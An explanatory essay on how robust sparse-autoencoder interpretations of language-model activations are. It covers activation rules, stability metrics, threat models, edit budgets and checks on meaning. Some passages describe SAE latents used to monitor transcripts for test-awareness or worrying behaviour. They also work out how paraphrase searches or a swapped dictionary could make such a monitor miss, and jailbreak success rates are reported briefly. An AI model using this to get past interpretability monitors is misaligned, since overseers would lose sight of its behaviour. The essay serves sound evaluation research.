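# Metrics and threat models for the robustness of sparse-dictionary interpretations of language models

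## What a sparse dictionary reads from a model, and what a robust reading is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to help describe them in words. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector, for each token at each layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common explanation called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few concepts are in use at once. An SAE learns a large dictionary of these directions and rewrites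 each activation vector as a combination of a few entries.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". People give latents short labels, look at which ones are active on a text, and draw a conclusion, called a reading, about what the model is representing. Here, a reading is robust if it stays the same when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, and changes when the meaning does.

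### From text to a conclusion

Write h for the activation vector. In the notation of Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The expression inside the brackets gives every latent a score. The activation function φ then sets most scores to zero to give z. A latent is active when its entry in z is above zero, and the active latents form the active set. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its entry in z and adds up the results to get ĥ. Training pushes ĥ close to h while keeping the active set small.

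The sizes vary widely. The activation vectors of Pythia-70M, one of the models in the 2023 work, have 512 entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced h with ĥ inside GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a dictionary this large therefore misses some of the information the model uses, and no reading based on the dictionary can include it.

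The choice of φ determines when a latent counts as active, and so what it takes to switch it on or off. There are three common choices.

ReLU keeps every positive score. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that this lets through false activations, because a latent's score is often slightly positive when the concept is absent. Lowering the bias b_enc removes them, but then the SAE underestimates the concept's strength when it is present. They propose JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, sets scores below θ to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged.

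TopK keeps the k highest scores on each input, where k is the active budget, and sets the rest to zero. Implementations usually add a ReLU afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that the ReLU made no visible difference in training, since the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable k. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, report that the kth-highest score is often negative as k grows, so a latent can be in the top k and still be inactive.

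The effect of a rewording depends on the activation rule. Suppose three latents have scores 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and a rewording changes only the last score, to 1.3. Under ReLU all three are active before and after. Under JumpReLU with every θ at 1.25, the third latent becomes active (an intrusion) and nothing else changes. Under TopK with k = 2, the third latent becomes active and displaces the second (a drop), although the second latent's score did not change. Huang and colleagues make the general point that under TopK a latent can become inactive because its competitors outrank it, even when the evidence for it is intact. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) draw a related consequence in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents cannot represent "yellow shovel" by keeping all the latents of "shovel" and adding some for "yellow", as one would expect, because each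 added latent must replace another. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that relaxes this constraint by letting the number of active latents differ from input to input.

Labels come from a separate procedure. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model samples of text on which a latent activates and had it write a description. The language model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other samples, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations became the label's score. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop",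 for which a label covering every "stop" still scores well. A text can therefore fit the label perfectly without activating the latent, even if no one has reworded the text.

The last step, from labelled latents to a conclusion, involves more choices than the equations suggest. An SAE usually processes one token at a time, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or particular tokens. Researchers have to reduce these to something they can interpret. Bolik and colleagues take the union of the active sets over the tokens of interest. Li and colleagues append the words "The previous sentence is about" and use only the final token. Anthropic's fellows averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one of their tests, a user asked for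 the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second would alert an auditor to the mistake. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that SAE outputs in general need further interpretation.

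Anthropic's researchers use readings to investigate transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly. They look for active latents linked to, for example, distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested, and can then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. The monitor misses a transcript it should have caught if such a latent drops out of the reading, and investigators pursue a false explanation if one intrudes.

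### Two ways for a reading to fail

Li and colleagues start from an idealisation. Suppose a true map exists from each text to the concepts it expresses and their strengths. Let d_c be the distance between two texts' concepts and d_z the distance between their latents. The SAE then fails if either of these pairs of texts exists:

- texts with similar meaning and dissimilar latents (d_c < ε_c while d_z > δ_z);
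- texts with different meaning and similar latents (d_c > δ_c while d_z < ε_z).

The evaluator picks the four thresholds. For d_z, Li and colleagues mostly use one minus the top-k overlap, which is the share of the k strongest latents that two inputs have in common. Nobody has the true concept map, so they count changed tokens as a stand-in for change in meaning. The definition also depends on whether a failing pair exists, and almost any dictionary will have one among all possible texts. Studies can more usefully report how often failures occur, or how little effort it takes to produce one.

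Most metrics detect only cases where the latents change but the meaning of the text doesn't. For example, Huang and colleagues define the feature sensitivity of latent i as the probability that i is active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original. A broken dictionary that outputs the same ten latents at the same strengths for every text would score perfectly on such metrics, even though its output carries no information about the text. Each of the ten latents would have a sensitivity of exactly 1, the top-k overlap between any text and its paraphrase would be 1, and no latent would ever flip.

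Real dictionaries contain milder versions of this. A latent that is active on 60% of all text will be active on about 60% of unrelated text, so a sensitivity of 0.7 is only slightly above its baseline, though it would be impressive for a latent active on 1% of text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few JumpReLU and TopK latents activate on more than 10% of tokens, and that these tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than about 80 latents, but they activate so often that they can raise the measured overlap between unrelated texts. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled pairs of unrelated texts. They wanted pairs whose overlap started below 0.30, but had to relax the limit to 0.35 for the smaller Gemma 2 model. They write that small models and their SAEs lack the capacity to tell unrelated inputs apart.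 A simple correction is to compute the same metric on pairs with different meanings and report the difference.

A dictionary with constant output is perfectly stable but gives an empty reading, and training rules it out because it cannot reconstruct anything. However, a dictionary can reconstruct well and still be completely unstable. Gao and colleagues describe a degenerate dictionary that is infinitely wide and has a single active latent per input. It reconstructs every vector perfectly because it has a latent for every point in the space, but it has no structure, and the slightest movement of h would select a different latent.

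Whether a flip counts against a latent depends on the latent's label. If a paraphrase removes all the words beginning with "w", for example, the letter-W latent should turn off. Huang and colleagues note that some latents may encode wording or syntax, and they treat sensitivity as a probe of reliability rather than a measure of meaning.

A harder question is whether people's sense of meaning or the model's should set the standard. An evaluation that feeds in text tests two maps at once, the model's from text to h and the SAE's from h to z. If the model represents a reworded sentence differently, a faithful SAE should show a difference, even when people see none. Bolik and colleagues found evidence of this gap between people and the model. They compared the overlap between active sets with human ratings of how typical an item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin),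 and found rank correlations around zero for most categories. The overlaps followed the model's own similarity structure more closely. This is partly reassuring for someone who wants to know what the model represents, but not for someone who needs a monitor to catch a kind of content as people define it. Separating the two maps requires also measuring h itself, which Li and colleagues did by training simple classifiers on the activations.

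### Two other properties with the same name

"Robust" can also mean that a second SAE, trained on the same model and data with a different random seed, learns the same latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call this feature stability and estimate, for each latent, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Latents often don't reappear; Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% were shared across seeds in one dictionary of 131,000 latents. This test changes the dictionary and keeps the text fixed, so a latent that survives every paraphrase could still be missing after retraining.

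The other property belongs to the language model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted an SAE into the model, so that later layers receive ĥ instead of h, and found that this made jailbreaks (prompts built to extract harmful output) less successful. Across six models, the median success rate of one strong attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, and that of another fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. Sparser SAEs also blocked more of the attacks built against the unmodified model. In one Gemma 2 model, these attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active latents per token and 21.2% of the time with about 310.

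Saiyed and colleagues score the model's output without using labels, so their scores don't measure whether a reading is right. They present their question as complementary to the one Li and colleagues raise. An SAE could well stop a jailbreak by discarding the part of h that the attack relied on, even if the reading of the prompt from its active set were wrong.

### Who might be interfering

A threat model states what an adversary is trying to do and what it can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences in machine learning, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For SAE readings, it helps to split capabilities into access (what the adversary can alter) and constraints (what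 it must leave intact).

The goal may be untargeted, to move the reading anywhere away from the original, or targeted, to make it resemble the reading of some chosen text. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the party sees at most the system's outputs, to white-box, where the party has the weights of both the model and the SAE. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that an adversary knows how the defence works, because methods seldom stay secret. The types of access that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes include control of the training data, the model and the inputs at test time. Constraints often set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much of the input may change, but they can also require the input to keep its function, as when malware must evade a detector and still work.

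*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a systematic treatment of colluding adversaries, uses a longer list of seven items that includes the party's role, such as data provider, model provider, model owner or client. Four cases cover most of what can happen to an SAE reading.

With no adversary, wording varies because people write differently, and the relevant figure is the average over ordinary paraphrases. An adversarial user controls only the text and has to keep the request intact enough to get the answer. A supplier provides training data, a pretrained model or the dictionary itself, and has to get it past the buyer's checks. The developer controls the weights and usually also the choice of dictionary, layer and labels, and is constrained only by what outsiders can verify. Li and colleagues borrow the term "adversarial context" from Bordt and colleagues, who used it to mean a conflict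 of interest between whoever supplies an explanation and whoever relies on it. That definition fits the developer better than it fits the prompt-writing user whom Li and colleagues study.

The same score means different things in these cases. Suppose a latent stays active on 90% of the paraphrases of texts that activate it. With no adversary, a monitor that relies on that latent misses about one such paraphrase in ten. A user who can see the latent and try ten independent paraphrases has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that leaves it inactive. If a supplier or developer can swap or retrain the dictionary after the test, the 90% may have been measured on a dictionary that is no longer in use.

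## How much of the text may change

A perturbation budget is easy to set for images. An image is a list of pixel values, so an evaluator can let each value change by up to some small ε, say 3% of its range. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the changed one, and the bars denote a norm, a measure of a vector's size. People can rarely see a change that small, so the limit also keeps the picture's content more or less fixed.

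Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no text 3% of the way from "profit" to "loss", and although a tokenizer gives each token a number, tokens with neighbouring numbers can be unrelated words. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that, for this reason, the usual Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes) does not directly apply to text. An evaluator could add a little noise to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens, but almost none of the resulting inputs would match any text a user could type.

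*SPARTA* (2025), a method for finding paraphrases that mislead image-segmentation models, comes closest to a continuous budget. It turns a whole sentence into one vector with a text autoencoder called SONAR, samples other vectors around it, and decodes each sample back into a sentence. The samples can be as close to the original vector as one likes, but nearby SONAR vectors don't always represent sentences with similar meanings. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two SONAR vectors, where 1 means that they point the same way. Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so a cutoff of 0.97 would reject the harmless edit and accept the negation.

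### What evaluators limit instead

The most common substitute for a norm is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The review counts characters, while Li and colleagues count tokens. The unit affects the distance, since inserting "not" and a space adds four characters but usually one token.

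Other studies cap the share of words replaced. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, allowed 10% of a text's words to be replaced, or three words if that was more. The limit was therefore roughly 10% for film reviews averaging 230 tokens, but 27% for tweets averaging 11 tokens, where the three-word minimum applied.

An evaluator can also keep the original words and allow only additions, such as a suffix. Many studies also limit how odd the new text may be. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text poorly, and closeness in meaning by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. Trouble with negation is common in embeddings, including SONAR's. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" receive high similarity, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal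 Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that even state-of-the-art embeddings capture negation only to a limited extent.

The kind of edit matters as well as its size, so these limits are not interchangeable. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) applied six kinds of edit to 1,000 prompts. They compared which latents were active in 27 SAEs before and after each edit, always at the end of a phrase that the edit had left intact. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either. Overlap averaged 0.78 after word substitutions and 0.69 after extra punctuation, but was only 0.36 to 0.39 after they added an irrelevant sentence, a distracting instruction or a wrapper such as "Prompt:" at the front.

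One substitution turned "Maya bought two tickets" into "Olivia bought two tickets", which changes who bought them. Adding "Prompt:" in front leaves the facts unchanged, yet edits of that type disturbed the active set far more than substitutions did. Within a single type of edit, more intense edits tended to produce larger recurring changes in latents, with correlations of 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for format wrappers.

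### Whether meaning follows edit distance

The stand-in that Li and colleagues use for change in meaning rests on an assumption, which they state explicitly. Write d_x for the token edit distance between two texts and d_c, as before, for the distance between their concepts. They assume that there are constants L₁ and L₂, both above zero, such that for all texts x and x′

L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′).

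Mathematicians call a map with this property bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound limits how much a few edits can change the meaning, while under the lower bound many edits must change it a lot. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by observing that small changes in a text typically shift its meaning slightly and gradually.

A few sentence pairs are enough to test it. The last pair below comes from Huang and colleagues, whose paraphrases often replace most of a sentence. The counts are in words and ignore capitals and commas.

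| Original | Changed text | Edits | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | The film is not good | 1 | Reversed |
| She sat on the sofa | She sat on the couch | 1 | Almost none |
| The dog bit the man | The man bit the dog | 2 | Roles swapped |
| Sales fell in August | In August sales fell | 4 | Almost none |
| Former secretary of state Hillary Clinton meets voters at a campaign rally | Hillary Clinton, the ex-secretary of state, engages with voters during a rally | 9 | Slight |

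The lower bound is false if even one pair of different texts means exactly the same thing, since d_c is then 0 and L₁ cannot be positive. If even "sofa" and "couch" differ slightly in meaning, the inequality can hold, but it is very weak. Suppose the negation changes the meaning by 1 unit and the nine-edit paraphrase changes it by 0.1. Then L₂ must be at least 1 and L₁ at most 0.1/9, or about 0.011. At best, the assumption limits the change in meaning from a one-token edit to between 0.011 and 1, a 90-fold range.

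The upper bound fails differently. It always holds if L₂ is the largest change in meaning that a single edit can cause, because any series of edits consists of single edits. But one edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a bound with that L₂ allows such reversals, which it was supposed to rule out.

How much this weakens a result depends on which bound it relies on. In their untargeted test, Li and colleagues search within the edit limit for the text whose latents differ most from the original's. This counts as a failure of the SAE only if the new text means roughly the same as the original, so they need the upper bound. Their justification for assuming this concerns typical edits, but the search looks for extreme ones. If the SAE is any good, the edits that change its latents most will often be the ones that change the meaning most, so the search favours edits for which the assumption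 is wrong.

Some of the published replacements change the meaning of the text. One turned "Federated sales decline in August" into "Federated defenses decline in August", and another turned "Colgate to cut workforce" into "Colgate mycelium cut workforce". A reading that stayed the same after either edit would have missed the change in meaning. These examples are good evidence that single tokens strongly influence a reading, but much weaker evidence that a reading changes while the meaning stays the same. Showing that requires a separate check on meaning.

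In practice, the targeted test needs only the upper bound, which concerns whether the edited text still means what the original did. The test treats a text many edits away from the target as different in meaning, but it doesn't need the lower bound to justify this because the datasets already pair texts with different meanings. For instance, the original is a harmful request and the target is a question about watches.

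The study's synonym test depends least on the assumption that the edits preserve meaning. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one token replaced by a synonym, and the average overlap in strongest latents was still only 66% to 73%. Some of the synonyms may change the meaning, but the procedure doesn't select for edits that do.

A small edit limit also excludes common rewordings. The Clinton paraphrase is nine edits from the original, so a one-token test would not cover it, though a monitor has to handle this sort of rewording every day. Passing the one-token test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to ordinary paraphrases.

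Edit distance is still useful for robustness, because researchers can sometimes prove a Lipschitz bound for a network, even though nobody can prove one for meaning. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained text classifiers whose outputs provably change by no more than a set amount per edit. When classifying news by topic, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.80% of texts against any one edit, and for 13.93% against any two. This kind of guarantee suits a topic classifier, because one edit seldom changes a text's topic, but it would not suit a full SAE reading, which ought to change when someone inserts "not".

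### One token is not one budget

Replacing one token changes a smaller share of a longer text, but a longer text also allows more such replacements. A text of n tokens has n(V − 1) possible one-token replacements, where V is the vocabulary size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) rounds the vocabulary size of those models to 256k and lists it exactly as 256,128, while the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 256,000. The difference hardly matters here. With V = 256,000, a 15-token text has 15 × 255,999, or about 3.8 million, one-token replacements.

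The texts that Li and colleagues used fall into three ranges of length:

| Texts | Typical length in tokens | One token as a share | One-token replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 5 to 10 | 10% to 20% | 1.3 to 2.6 million |
| Harmful requests, film reviews | 10 to 20 | 5% to 10% | 2.6 to 5.1 million |
| Sentences on art and science | 20 to 30 | 3% to 5% | 5.1 to 7.7 million |

Changing one token alters a smaller share of a longer text, which could make a dictionary look more robust, but a longer text also offers more possible edits, which could make the dictionary look less robust. A score for "one token" mixes these two effects. Vocabulary size similarly complicates comparisons between models. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, about half as many as Gemma 2's, so the same edit limit allows about half as many replacements for each token.

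Because so many replacements are possible, a reading can be stable in ordinary use and still fail under a search. If only one replacement in a million moved the reading a long way, a writer who changed a token at random would almost never hit one. But a 15-token text would have about four of them on average, and a search only has to find one.

Allowing two replacements makes exhaustive testing impractical. There are 105 ways to choose two positions out of 15, and each position has 255,999 alternatives, which gives 105 × 255,999², or about 7 trillion, texts. Checking them all for a single sentence would take about 80 days at a million texts per second.

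### What happens to the text as the limit grows

Allowing more replacements also tends to make the text worse. The clearest measurements come from studies of LIME, which explains a classifier's decision by deleting random words from the text, fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions, and ranking the words by their weight in that model. The measured effect on the text also applies to work on SAEs, at least for searches that swap one word at a time, but the success rates don't, because SAE readings are lists of latents rather than ranked lists of words.

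Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, replaced words in a text until its explanation differed from the original explanation by a set threshold. In a 48-word description of headaches, the mildest threshold took one replacement, which turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers". Stricter thresholds took two, four and seven replacements, and in the last version the pills "don't appears to aiding much". Across their symptom descriptions, under one of the measures they compared, the average share of words replaced rose from 13% at the mildest threshold to 23% at the strictest, and their perplexity measure rose from 1.98 to 6.35. These averages cover only successful searches, so the set of texts differs somewhat between thresholds.

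Embedding similarity fell only slightly despite the decline, from 0.88 to 0.83. A limit on similarity alone also lets through text that no patient would write. In the 2023 study of LIME, the replacements that Burger and colleagues made for one classifier raised the perplexity of symptom descriptions from 12.3 to 47.5, while similarity to the original fell only from 1 to 0.88.

For an SAE, garbled text makes a changed reading hard to interpret. The latents may have changed because the reading is fragile, or because the model's activations reflect that the sentence no longer makes sense. Many edits don't necessarily garble a sentence. The Clinton paraphrase needs nine, but it reads well because the whole sentence was rewritten. An evaluator who wants to test large changes in wording should therefore paraphrase whole sentences instead of making many separate substitutions.

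### Search effort is part of the budget

Two studies can allow the same edits and reach different results because one searched more thoroughly. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separates the search algorithm, the set of texts it may choose from, and the amount of searching, which attack studies often change together. If a new algorithm is introduced with looser rules about which words it may use, either change could explain a higher success rate.

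In the LIME studies, Burger and colleagues compared two ways of choosing edits under the same cap on replaced words. When they picked both the position and the replacement at random, the top-ranked words moved by 3.5 places on average. When they ordered the positions by their effect on the prediction and picked the most damaging replacement at each, they moved by 6.1 places.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, compared that step-by-step search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and recombines the best. In one setting, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 9% to 45% but took about 250% more time per text. It did worse in some other settings, and the samples were small, at about twenty texts per dataset. The two searches also found different kinds of edit. In a description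 of a rash, each search changed one word, and both edits passed every limit. The step-by-step search replaced "knees" with "hips", which changes the symptom. The genetic algorithm replaced "covered" with "encompassed", which leaves the symptom the same.

When an attack searches by querying the model, the number of queries is an easy measure of its effort. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports averages of about 52 to 3,300 queries per text across the attacks and settings it compares, and also counts successes under fixed query limits. An attacker whom a service cuts off after 100 queries is much more constrained than one allowed 3,000, even if both may change only one word.

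Access to gradients also matters. Gradients estimate how the score would change for every possible token at once, which lets a search focus on promising tokens, but computing them requires the model's weights. Li and colleagues used gradients to shortlist 300 tokens at each position. In the targeted test on the whole list of latents, they then scored 200 candidates per round for 30 rounds. For a 15-token text with one added position for a suffix, that comes to 96,000 scored candidates across the 16 positions, or at most 2.3% of the 4.1 million texts that the edit limit allows. If ten of those texts would succeed, a random sample of 96,000 would include at least one only about 21% of the time. Gradients can greatly improve those odds, but the edit distance is one token with or without them.

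Li and colleagues also ran their search on a single graphics processor, and they expect that more memory or more rounds would produce stronger results. They report the average over all positions, but an adversary who can choose the position would use the best one.

A usable statement of the budget therefore has to cover the search as well as the edit. The targeted test above replaces or appends one token, trying every position separately and averaging the results over positions. It allows gradients, scores up to 6,000 candidates per position, and sets no limit on fluency or similarity. The synonym test has the same edit distance, but its budget is 50 versions written by a language model, without gradients or any search for the worst case.

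## Whether the meaning stayed the same

A limit on edits controls how much of the text changes. A change in the dictionary's reading counts against it only if something else stayed fixed. That could be the meaning of the text as people judge it, the information in the model's activations, or the model's output. Suppose someone rewords "The committee approved the plan" as "The plan won the committee's approval". Most people would say the meaning is the same. The activation vector h will differ at least slightly because it depends on the exact tokens, so the test is whether it still contains the same information. The output stays the same if the model would answer questions about the two sentences in the same way.

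Each combination points to a different part of the chain from text to reading:

| Meaning to people | Information in activations | Output | Likely source of the changed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The SAE or its labels |
| Same | Changed | Same | The model encodes the wording, but the difference doesn't affect this output |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The model, which reacts to the wording |
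| Changed | Same | Same | The SAE or its labels; the model missed the change in meaning |
| Changed | Changed | Either | The text, so the reading should change |
| Either | Same | Changed | Unclear, because the check on the activations missed something |

In the last row, the output changed but the activations seemed to stay the same. The model computes its output from its activations, so the evaluator probably looked at the wrong layer or token, or tested too coarse a property.

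When people see no difference between two inputs but the model's activations differ, a better dictionary would not make the interpretation more stable. An interpretation can also wrongly stay the same when the meaning has changed. If the activations changed too, the SAE failed to capture the change. If they did not, the model failed to represent it, and no dictionary trained on those activations could recover it.

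### Checks on meaning

The most direct check is to ask people. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had raters compare new texts with a latent's known examples on a four-point scale from "indistinguishable" to "unrelated", without knowing where each new text came from. Such ratings measure resemblance, which is a looser standard than having the same meaning, since two sentences can both be about watermelons and make different claims.

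People can also reasonably disagree about whether a rewording keeps the meaning. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) give an example in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, where "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" is reworded as "I saw the man with a telescope", which could also mean that the speaker used the telescope. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) skipped human evaluation in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* because it is expensive and doesn't scale.

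A cheaper method is to have a language model write the paraphrases and trust it to follow an instruction to preserve the meaning. This often works, but the meaning sometimes shifts slightly. In one example from Ertan and colleagues, a commenter complains that there is "not enough difference" in quality of life between the working poor and unemployed people on public assistance. The model's paraphrase describes the disparity as "quite small", which states the same fact without the complaint, so a latent that represents disapproval could correctly be inactive on the paraphrase.

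Errors like this limit how high the scores can go. If 10% of the paraphrases change the meaning, a perfect latent that switches off on all of that 10% will have a measured sensitivity of only 0.90. An evaluator needs to estimate the error rate, for instance from human ratings of a sample, before treating small differences between dictionaries as meaningful.

Sentence embeddings can screen large numbers of paraphrases automatically, but they have trouble with negation and can miss differences that affect another model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied the scores that language models give to the labels of latents. It varied the text corpus, the sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. Two embedding-based measures rated the labels as highly similar throughout, even when the scores varied a lot.

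Fuzzing, one of these scores, measures whether a language model can tell from the label if the right tokens are marked. When the researchers reworded the labels, stable differences between latents accounted for only 24% of the variance in this score for one model's latents and 27% for another's. Some of the remaining variance may be noise in the scoring, so this doesn't prove that the reworded labels meant different things. But the labels were not interchangeable for the model that used them, despite their high similarity.

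A linear probe checks the activations h instead. It is a small classifier that computes w · h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a text was a harmful request, business news, positive in sentiment, or about art or the humanities. The probes got the label wrong at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the one-token changes.

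That is good evidence that the broad label was still present in the activations, but the finer content could have changed. A change δ in h does not affect the probe's result whenever w · δ = 0. If h has 512 entries, such changes span 511 of the 512 dimensions. A good probe for business news should give the same answer for "Profits rise at Colgate" and "Profits fall at Colgate", even though a good reading should differ between the two.

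Li and colleagues also report the probes' accuracy and misses on texts that all have the label. A probe that predicted "yes" far too often would look stable on those texts, so false positives matter too. It would be more informative to train a probe for the label of each latent studied. If that probe still succeeded on a reworded text after the latent had stopped activating, the information would be in h and the SAE would have lost it.

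The model's own summaries can serve as a check on its output. Li and colleagues had the model complete "The previous sentence is about" for both the original and the changed text, and compared the results by hand. They use the same phrase for their SAE readings. The inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries, but a short summary omits most of the content. For example, "a company cutting jobs" could summarise the same headline about any company.

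Li and colleagues suggest that some differences between the summaries may be due to random sampling. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token avoids this problem. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

### A geometric account of invariance

Dasgupta and colleagues go further than a probe by looking, without an SAE, for all the directions in h that respond to meaning but not to wording. They call a representation invariant if it stays similar across paraphrases and differs between texts with different meanings, which are the same two conditions that make a reading robust.

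The researchers built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with changed meanings. For "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", a mild change of meaning is "What is the national currency of France?", and a large one is "What is the longest river in South America?". They used half of the paraphrases and half of the changed sentences to find the directions, and the rest to test them.

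Let Δ be the difference between a variant's activation vector and the original's. Averaging the matrix ΔΔᵀ over the paraphrases gives S_sp, and averaging it over the sentences with changed meanings gives S_sc. For any direction v, the ratio

λ(v) = (vᵀ S_sc v) / (vᵀ S_sp v)

is the mean squared movement along v when the meaning changes, divided by the mean squared movement when only the wording does. A direction with movements of 9 and 1 has a ratio of 9, while one with movements of 2 and 4 has a ratio of 0.5. The directions with the highest ratios are the solutions of a generalised eigenvalue problem,

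S_sc v = λ (S_sp + εI) v,

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dasgupta and colleagues call the part of h along the top directions invariant and the rest nuisance.

To test whether the model uses these parts as their names suggest, they replaced one part of a sentence's activation vector with the same part of another sentence's vector and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the swap. The ranges below cover nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

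| Part replaced | Taken from a paraphrase | Taken from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.034 to 0.052 | 0.337 to 0.427 |
| Nuisance | 0.118 to 0.149 | 0.109 to 0.138 |

The invariant part behaves as the account predicts. Replacing it with the invariant part of a paraphrase hardly changes the output, while using one from a sentence with a different meaning has roughly eight to ten times the effect. The results for the nuisance part are less clear. Swapping in a paraphrase's nuisance part changes the output about three times as much as swapping in its invariant part, so the model's next word depends on wording as well as meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably retains some meaning.

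Ten paraphrases can vary along at most ten of the thousands of dimensions in h. In all the others, ε sets the denominator, so a direction can look invariant just because none of the ten happened to move along it. The held-out sentences reduce this risk somewhat. The directions also apply only near one original sentence, so an evaluator would need a new set of variants for each text.

The geometry can show how a model separates meaning from wording only after people have decided which variants change the meaning, so the method also relies on them deciding correctly. For "Describe the cognitive benefits of regular meditation practice", the dataset labels "Explain the mental effects of consistent meditation practice" a paraphrase and "Describe the psychological benefits of regular meditation practice" a change of meaning. Many readers would judge the second variant at least as close to the original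 as the first.

### Latents that ought to change

Latents such as the letter-W one track a word, a spelling or a grammatical form, so requiring them to stay active under every paraphrase would penalise them for being accurate. For example, a latent might be active when the subject of a sentence is plural. "The members vote on Friday" and "The committee votes on Friday" can describe the same event, but the model has to treat the first subject as plural and the second as singular to choose the right verb form. The latent should therefore be inactive on the second sentence. If it stayed active, its feature sensitivity would improve, but its label would be wrong.

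*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such latents and the tokens that the model generates as variables in a causal diagram, and defines a latent's meaning by the causal chains it takes part in. On this view, the plural latent's meaning depends on whether it affects the choice between "vote" and "votes", and paraphrases are irrelevant.

The mix of latents may also depend on the layer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active very often and found mostly structural ones in early layers, ones related to meaning in the middle layers, and ones related to the upcoming output in the last layers. If rarer latents follow the same pattern, a paraphrase test on an early layer will include many latents that should flip.

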